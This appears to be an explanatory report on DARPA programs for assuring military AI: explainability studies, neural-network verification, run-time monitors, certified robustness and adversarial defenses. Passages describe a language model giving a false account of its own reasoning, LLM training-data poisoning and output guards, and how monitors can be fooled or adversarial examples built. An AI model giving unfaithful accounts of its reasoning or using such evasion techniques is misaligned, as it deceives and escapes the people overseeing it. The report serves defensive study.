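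*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a study from Oregon State University, came closer to testing that. In it, 124 students without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack before seeing its move and any explanation. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars that broke down the score the agent expected from each move, one saw both and one saw neither. Students who saw both described the agent's strategy significantly better afterwards than those who saw neither.

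But they did not get better at predicting it. Accuracy varied widely from move to move, and no group improved over the session. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, every group did worse than random guessing. At three of the points, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best, apparently because the first group had too much to take in. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues later warned that the usual ways of scoring such predictions can mislead, so the result may be better than it looks. Still, the study directly tested the program's theory and found that explanations improved understanding but not prediction.

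Oregon State got a stronger result by changing what people did with the explanations. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted the Army's after-action review, in which soldiers compare what should have happened with what did. Experienced players looked for flaws in the reasoning of an agent that played a version of StarCraft II. They all had the same explanations, but those who followed the review procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

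Practice can help people predict a model even without explanations. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), a paper from outside the program, found that existing explanations did not make a question-answering model more predictable, but that methods treating it as a black box did, since people could learn how the model behaves from its answers.

### Trust without better prediction

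The program's teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek's 2021 summary, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reported that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong, and that they improve performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations did.

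More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's answers, including the wrong ones. This effect would worsen the misplaced confidence in the Air Force's target-recognition program.

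Users may not notice a bad explanation either. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial at MIT in which people guessed the ages of faces in photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's guess improved their accuracy. Adding a saliency map did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when the map was randomly generated.

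The case for giving explanations to testers is stronger than the case for giving them to operators. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argued that an explanation rarely helps someone judge a single decision unless it lets them check the answer, but that a faithful one may help to debug a system or predict how it will generalize. In an experiment with the video game Breakout, reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers trained an agent on screens with added dots that gave away good moves. From video alone, about two-thirds of viewers thought the agent was watching the ball. With saliency maps, two-thirds said it was watching the dots. Anyone who knows this can predict that the agent will play badly without the dots, which its score on screens with dots would not show.

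### Whether the map reflects the computation

The main objection to explanations of this kind is that they can look right but have little to do with what the model computes. A heat map that outlines a truck looks convincing to someone who knows where the truck is, but an edge detector would outline it too.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change drastically. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, a popular method, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which produces particularly crisp pictures, stayed almost the same until the randomization reached the lowest layers.

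The researchers also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training pictures, because the labels have no real relation to them. On pictures of handwritten digits, some methods still highlighted the shape of the digit, much as they did for a properly trained network. A user who relied on those maps would have concluded that the network was using the right part of the picture, even though it had learned nothing useful about digits.

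These results are evidence against particular methods, and passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. RISE is less vulnerable to the problem because it builds its map entirely from the classifier's outputs. But a picture covered in black patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the patches themselves may cause part of the change in output.

Researchers who validate explanations by intervention reply that they can test a map instead of judging it by its looks. If the map marks the dust as important, they can remove the dust and see whether the truck probability falls. RISE's developers deleted pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how fast the probability dropped. Gunning and Aha describe a team at Charles River Analytics that built causal models of a network by systematically adding and removing concepts that people recognize. In the study by Alipour and colleagues,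 one group could redraw the attention map and see how the system's answer changed.

This reply is good but limited. An intervention can prove that dust matters in the pictures the researchers tried, but not that nothing else matters, and it can't predict the effect of something that was in none of them. Interventions may be most useful for choosing tests. Once testers suspect that a detector relies on dust, they know to stage trials without dust.

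### The toolkit and later interpretability work

DARPA collected the teams' code, papers and reports on a public site, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Kitware, which had been part of the Berkeley team, developed the open-source package XAITK-Saliency, which includes RISE and related masking methods. The package is the saliency tool in the Pentagon's JATIC test software. This tool for testers is the program's most visible product for the military, although the program was designed for analysts and operators.

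*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that, as of 2025, results from user studies still often conflict on trust, understanding and performance, mainly because researchers evaluate explanations differently.

Work on the internals of language models gives more support to the idea of predicting failures, because researchers in that field routinely test explanations by intervening on the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed this tendency. This suggests that the model will invent facts when it recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. Manipulating these features made the model invent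 facts about a person it had never heard of, which supported the account.

They also found that the model's account of its reasoning could be false. When asked how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

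A readable explanation may also be a worse predictor than an unreadable one. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared two ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. On unfamiliar kinds of requests, detectors built from features people can interpret did worse than a simple linear classifier trained directly on the activity.

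## Formal verification and run-time monitoring in Assured Autonomy and later programs

A saliency map can show that a detector relies on dust, but a tester still has to try pictures without dust one at a time. Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once. A program called a verifier takes a trained network, a region and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds at every point in the region. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program (2018 to 2022) tried to extend such proofs from single networks to whole vehicles, and to find a substitute where no proof was available.

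### A proof by interval arithmetic

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad y = 3 - 2h.$$

ReLU, the most common neuron function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Let the input $x$ be a sensor reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the property be that $y$ is positive.

1. $2x - 1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
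2. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and $h$ also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. A larger $h$ gives a smaller $y$, so $y$ lies between $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$ and $3 - 1.6 = 1.4$.

The output is therefore positive for every reading in the range, which testing a million readings could not prove. For a real network, the verifier does the same arithmetic for each neuron, layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

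Interval arithmetic is imprecise because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference is always zero. But if each neuron lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic gives a difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This slack grows from layer to layer until the verifier can't rule anything out, so a failed proof is not evidence that the property is false.

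Better verifiers record each neuron's limits as formulas in terms of the input instead of plain numbers. In the example, both neurons equal $x$, so the verifier can tell that their difference, $x - x$, is zero. The bounds are still somewhat loose wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, because the verifier must enclose a bent line between two straight ones.

Branch and bound removes that slack by splitting the problem. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a range of −0.5 to 1.5. If the verifier treats negative and positive $x$ separately, the neuron is 0 in one case and $x$ in the other, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.5. But 50 neurons whose inputs could be negative or positive produce about $10^{15}$ cases, so a good verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose and drops each case once it has settled it.

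For an image classifier, the region is usually a set of small changes to one picture, such as raising or lowering any pixel's brightness by one or two levels. The property is that the correct label still gets the highest score. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula bounds with branch and bound. It solved 94 percent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up solved 92 percent without a wrong answer, even though its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude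 Code. The table shows the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
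| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, whereas the transformer problems let every pixel change and involve functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also left out the easiest cases, so verifiers would do better on a random sample. Randomized smoothing, a statistical method from research on adversarial attacks, can certify larger classifiers.

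A proof is also only as trustworthy as the verifier that produced it. On the transformer benchmark, a lower-ranked tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers had filtered out cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to catch a tool that wrongly declared everything safe. The organizers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong, and the winner also had one answer marked wrong. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

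Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network classified 83.5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0 percent both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. For changes of eight levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 percent of these pictures right, but almost none of their results can be proved robust.

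### Assured Autonomy and conditional evidence

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017. In the briefing for bidders, *Assured Autonomy*, program manager Sandeep Neema (2017) started from the amount of testing required, citing a RAND Corporation report that estimated traditional testing of a self-driving car would take 11 billion miles and 500 years. Existing safety standards did not help much because, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, current methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in use.

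Assured Autonomy was scheduled to run from May 2018 to April 2022. One of its four technical areas built tools for verification and simulation at design time. Another developed run-time monitors and training methods that stay within safety limits. A third worked on assurance cases, and a fourth supplied the vehicles.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe. For a taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. It could rest on two smaller claims, that the vision network estimates the aircraft's position accurately and that the steering works if the estimate is accurate. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a proof or a test record.

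Evidence about a learned component usually holds only under some condition, such as the camera's images resembling the training images. Neema called this conditional evidence. The program's main idea was to have a monitor check the condition continuously. If the images stop resembling the training data, the evidence no longer supports the claim about the vision network, and the system should change what it is doing.

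The briefing included targets that it labeled as illustrations. By the last phase, monitoring was to use at most 10 percent of the system's computing resources, and the number of physical trials was to fall by a factor of 1,000, from at least 10,000 to as few as 10. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so nearly all the assurance would have had to come from models, simulations and proofs.

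### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing supplied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a taxiway. Its vision network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error. A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

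A team from the University of California, Berkeley, received the network but no description of its training images. The team used its VerifAI toolkit to vary conditions such as the aircraft's starting position, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing each time. This method searches systematically for failures but does not prove that none exist.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes live trials on a small test aircraft at the end of the first phase. When an obstacle appeared, the monitoring software detected it and steered the aircraft around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its pictures, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The trials demonstrated detection and response but did not include a proof that TaxiNet estimates positions correctly, although DARPA wrote that the tools were "provably enhancing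 system safety".

Stanford University researchers, funded by NASA and the National Science Foundation, produced a proof for a moving aircraft. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had pointed out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that robustness on individual images does not establish how a system will behave over many steps. They searched for the likeliest sequences of image disturbances that make the aircraft fail. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, then verified a smaller network for the same task, which takes grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They used reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could be in after each step.

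1. They trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It takes a position, a heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible, and draws what the camera would see.
2. They joined the generator to the taxiing network. The result has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for a verifier to handle.
3. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce.
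4. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out every cell the aircraft could be in one step later.
5. They marked all cells off the runway as unsafe, then kept marking any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one.

In symbols, $F(c)$ is 1 for a cell off the runway, and for every other cell

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathrm{next}(c)} F(c'),$$

where $\mathrm{next}(c)$ is the set of cells from step 4. If $F(c)$ is 0, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If it is 1, the answer is unknown, because step 4 overestimates where the aircraft can go.

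The aircraft was provably safe from any position on the runway if its heading error was fairly small. In most of the unknown cells, the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outward. Katz and colleagues also ran the calculation forward from every starting point on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of possible states shrank to a small region near the center and stayed there.

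But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images of a 200-meter stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator could produce. Most were close, but an exact match was unlikely, so strictly the proof may not cover even the training images. The proof also assumes that the controller acts exactly once a second, a simplification that *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) later addressed.

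### Handing control to a simpler controller

When engineers cannot verify a learned component, they can try to make its errors harmless by adding a simple backup controller that they can verify and a monitor that switches control between the two. This design is often called a Simplex architecture.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. At each check, the monitor calculates every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If all of them lie in $R$, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, while the vehicle is still in $R$. The vehicle therefore never leaves $R$, and the proof assumes nothing about the learned controller.

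For example, suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs 6.25 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the aircraft can travel another meter before the next check, so the backup must take over at the first check that finds the obstacle less than 7.25 meters away. The obstacle is then at least 6.25 meters away, which is just enough room to stop.

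This proof assumes that the monitor measures the distance correctly. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 5 meters away, the monitor will leave the learned controller in charge for too long and apply the verified brakes too late. The problem is worse if the monitor uses the same camera as the learned controller, because one bad image can then cause errors in both. An independent sensor helps if it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

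False alarms are less dangerous but can make the system useless. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will stop the aircraft three or four times an hour. An enemy could also trigger alarms, for instance by shining a light into the camera. Stopping is safe on an empty taxiway, but not on an active runway or under fire.

Other Assured Autonomy teams worked on similar designs. HRL Laboratories used computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of an Army off-road vehicle's learned parts, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle deviated from those models. Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked on an undersea vehicle for inspecting seafloor structures.

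DARPA later described the limits of this approach in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the solicitation for a follow-up program. The solicitation credits Assured Autonomy with tools for verification and monitoring and a framework for assurance cases, but says the tools find defects faster than anyone can reliably fix them, since the only repair is retraining, which may not work. Frequent use of the backup keeps a vehicle safe but compromises its mission.

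### ANSR: symbolic reasoning with learning

ANSR tries to improve the learned component itself. DARPA hypothesizes that many of the component's failures happen because a neural network can't use background knowledge and treats related observations as independent. For example, a tracker might report that a truck has driven through a building at 300 kilometers an hour. A system that also reasons with a map and a rule about vehicle speeds could reject that answer and look for a better one.

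The solicitation outlines a scheme in which training alternates between fitting a network to data and searching for a combination of equations, rules or small programs that reproduces the same data. In use, the system revises its answer until the network and the symbolic part agree. Verifiers can analyze the symbolic part more easily than millions of weights. As evidence for the approach, DARPA cites an agent that learned its policy as a short, verifiable program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment.

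The planned demonstration is a drone that surveys a crowded city without help and builds a picture of who is where. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", with a human supervisor controlling its release. The solicitation sets two main targets:

- The complete system should improve on current baselines by an order of magnitude, on measures such as the completeness and accuracy of the picture it builds. DARPA projected that existing object recognition would be right about 60 percent of the time with a moderate amount of training data, so for accuracy the target can only mean something like ten times fewer errors.
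- Performance should fall by less than 5 percent when a separate red team changes the scene, for example by altering the types of vehicles or how they move.

The second target is more relevant to untested conditions, although it covers only changes the red team thinks of. On the original schedule, the program's last phase should end around January 2027. Public program-wide scores against either target are hard to find. ANSR has supported work on verification, and Ladner and colleagues name it among the funders of the research behind their competition report.

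The plan's first-phase experiment on safe maneuvers assumes perfect perception, which shows how hard perception is. Symbolic rules can be used to prove that a drone avoids every building on its map, but a network still has to recognize any building that is not on the map.

### Generative models in 2026

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) wrote that the ability to guarantee the behavior of generative models "remains limited". Existing guarantees cover small models or narrow properties.

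For a language model, the closest equivalent to a proof about an image classifier is a proof that no tiny change to the numbers representing a prompt can change the next word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety factor of 2 because random sampling and attacks had found false certificates at a factor of 1.5. They found none at 2, which is good evidence but not a proof. Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only one word after slight changes to one prompt, and would not establish whether that word was true or safe.

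*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with an attacker who tampers with training data. The defender splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and has the models vote on the next word. If 70 of 100 models vote for a harmless word and 10 for a harmful one, the attacker must corrupt at least 30 shards to produce a tie, because each corrupted shard can switch only one model's vote. This bound holds whatever data the attacker chooses, but the defender has to train many models, each on a small share of the data.

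*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces an unsafe output. A probabilistic bound suits models that generate text by random sampling. According to the paper, earlier estimates of such rare events had no guarantees of accuracy.

Another approach is to put a guard on the model's output, much like the monitor on an aircraft. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce every possible output, no guard can exactly enforce an undecidable policy, meaning one for which no algorithm can judge every output correctly. An example is a rule that any program the model writes must eventually stop. A guard can still be sound, meaning it never lets a forbidden output through, but it must then block infinitely many permitted ones.

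This theorem does not apply if outputs have a maximum length, because an exact guard could then in principle be a finite list. Engineers can also work around it by restricting a model to programs that come with a proof, though the guard will then reject some good ones. In practice, writing down the policy is often the harder task, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer or a misleading summary.

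### Perception without a written specification

The same objection applies to most proofs about vision. A verifier needs a mathematical statement of what the network should do, and perception tasks usually don't have one. Katz and colleagues write that specifying the inputs for their taxiing network would mean defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway"; an engineer who could write that definition would have little need for a learned network.

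Correct behavior is easy to specify for some learned systems. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the two aircraft, so engineers can state in a line what the network should advise when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. For networks that process images, researchers mostly verify robustness to small pixel changes because they can define it precisely. That robustness is useful, but it has little to do with how a network handles fog, camouflage or a new type of vehicle.

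Researchers have found partial substitutes. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses camera geometry to calculate how a runway should look from each position of a landing aircraft. This is more solid than a trained generator, but it relies on the runway's shape being simple and known in advance, and an enemy's decoy is neither. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove AI systems safe against a formal model of the world, faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

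A proof can also leave out the images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes Boeing's taxiing system by letting the vision network's estimates take any value, then works out the conditions the estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the same system with probabilities and calculates a chance of failure.

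Proofs are probably most useful in systems that rely on vision when the problem is divided this way. Engineers might prove, for example, that an aircraft stays within 1.5 meters of the centerline as long as every position estimate is accurate to within half a meter. They would still need test data to find out whether the estimates are that accurate on a wet taxiway at dusk.

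## The GARD program and certified resistance to attack

Good results on test data are weak evidence that a system will withstand an opponent who searches for inputs that make it fail. Around 2013, two research groups independently discovered that such inputs are easy to find, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Changes that a person would hardly notice made classifiers give the wrong answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program, which opened in 2019, funded defenses against them and a way to test those defenses.

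### How small changes add up

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is positive. An attacker can lower every number that has a positive weight by one brightness level and raise every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Nobody would see the difference, but every change lowers the total. If the weights are of similar size, the total falls by almost 400 times as much as typical random noise of the same strength would move it, because most of the noise cancels out. Neural networks are more complicated, but many of them behave similarly over small distances. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with noisy pictures and still be easy to attack.

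Attackers can also change the object instead of the picture. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Bruce Draper, who later managed GARD, said in *Episode 6* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast that malware makers had fooled a company's commercial AI malware detector and then attacked the company's customers.

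Any claim of resistance needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the network and all its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker can't query the network at all, and has to develop the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers.

Most research limits how much an attacker can change an image's pixel values. One common limit caps the change to any one pixel, for example at 8 brightness levels out of 255. Another caps the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

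### Training against the worst case

The standard defense is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. $S$ is the set of changes the threat model allows. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the pictures themselves, while adversarial training lowers it on the worst allowed version of each picture.

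To find a bad version, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). With a limit of 8 levels it works as follows.

1. Start from a random picture within 8 levels of the original.
2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and move it 2 levels that way.
3. Bring any pixel that is now more than 8 levels from the original back to the limit.
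4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, seven times in all, and train the network on the result with the correct label.

This takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The task is also harder, because the network must give the same answer throughout a region around each picture instead of at a single point. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some of the networks assigned every picture to the same class.

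On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, the large network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network got 56.1 percent right when the attacker took one step, 50.0 percent with seven steps and 45.8 percent with twenty.

Those figures fall as the attacker searches harder, which is the method's main weakness as a guarantee. If training could find the highest loss any allowed attack can cause, and that loss were small, no allowed attack would work. PGD finds a picture with a high loss, but there may be another with a higher one. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures and found very similar losses each time. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the worst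 case.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works for any classifier, however large. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker makes a small change to the picture, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

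The proof calculates how much it can change at most. Let the noise be Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose the classifier labels a share $p_A$ of the copies "truck". The attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$. The worst possible classifier for the defender has a straight boundary at right angles to that move, with all the errors on the far side. In the direction of the move, the cloud is a bell curve, and the boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from its center. ($\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it.) The move brings the center $d/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the share of "truck" votes is still at least

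$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big).$$

By the same reasoning, a runner-up label that began with a share $p_B$ now has at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. "Truck" wins as long as its minimum exceeds the runner-up's maximum, which holds for every $d$ below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. The two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.65$, or about 1.16. At that distance, the guaranteed share of "truck" votes has fallen from 99 to 50 percent. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these vote shares alone.

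In practice, nobody knows the exact shares, so the defender estimates them by sampling, which makes the certificate probabilistic. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all come out as "truck", the defender can be 95 percent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. Ten times as many copies raise that bound to 0.999 but the radius only to about 1.55, so the computation needed grows quickly with the radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a variant that is almost ten times faster.

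More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but also makes the pictures harder to recognize. The table shows the effect on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier provably gets right under any attack within the radius.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
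| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The other leading method limits how fast a network's scores can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores never move further than the input does, measured by L2 distance. If "truck" scores 2.0 and the runner-up 0.6, the certified radius is the gap of 1.4 divided by the square root of 2, or about 1. This takes one run of the network instead of hundreds, and the guarantee holds with certainty. Such networks used to be small and comparatively inaccurate, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these networks and smoothing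 are the best certified methods for L2 distance.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can turn one number in the picture from black to white, or change a thousand numbers by about 9 levels each. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than one level per number. Interval bounds and other verification methods certify similarly small regions, though they usually limit the change to each pixel.

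Ordinary changes to a scene are far larger by this measure. Thin haze that alters every number by 10 levels moves the picture a distance of about 15. A sticker that covers 5 percent of the picture and alters it by 100 levels moves it about 34. Turning the camera a few degrees can move it further still, since almost every pixel then shows something slightly different. The classifier may handle all of these changes well, but the certificate does not cover them. It also does not cover pictures of a new type of vehicle, because they are not small changes to old pictures.

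A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. If the smoothed classifier confidently labels a truck as a bus, the certificate guarantees that the label will still be "bus" after any small change to the input. Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to certifying correctness for a new input, because doing so would require already having the true answer.

### GARD's design and targets

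DARPA funded neither of the founding results. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged a grant from Bosch. Both papers appeared before GARD's planned start in December 2019.

GARD did fund later work on smoothing, according to the papers' acknowledgments, and this work usefully extended the existing method. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended certificates from a classifier's label to its confidence. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) added noise inside the network instead of to the picture. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) analyzed how training on noisy pictures affects the smoothed classifier.

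DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, planned 48 months of work in three phases and divided the work into theory, defenses and evaluation. DARPA wanted defenses against whole categories of attack, on sound and video as well as images, and at least one physical test in each phase. But it ran GARD as basic research. Military systems and datasets were out of scope, and research teams had to use published attacks rather than invent new ones.

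Two scores measured a defense. Let $N$ be a system's accuracy without an attack and $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defense. $B$ is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as Mądry's, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. The scores are

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

DFOM (defense figure of merit) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. DIBD (defense improvement over baseline defense) compares the accuracy the new defense restores with the accuracy the existing defense restores.

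| Target (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

Some of these targets could not be met unless the existing defense was very bad. Suppose an attack cuts a detector's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and the existing defense restores it to 40. A perfect new defense would restore 80 points, which is only 2.7 times the existing defense's 30 and would miss the final target for pictures. For sound and video, a perfect defense could restore 100 times as much as the existing one only if the existing one restored no more than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. DARPA may have expected existing defenses to be that weak, since there had been little work on either.

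Draper counted about 15 partners, most of them universities. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. On its *GARD* page, DARPA credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the program's public tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) gives developers standard attacks and defenses to try on their models. Armory, a testbed for evaluators, runs complete scenarios, such as tracking a pedestrian on video, recognizing speech or training on poisoned data, and measures how far performance falls. The APRICOT dataset contains over 1,000 photographs of scenes with printed patches designed to fool object detectors.

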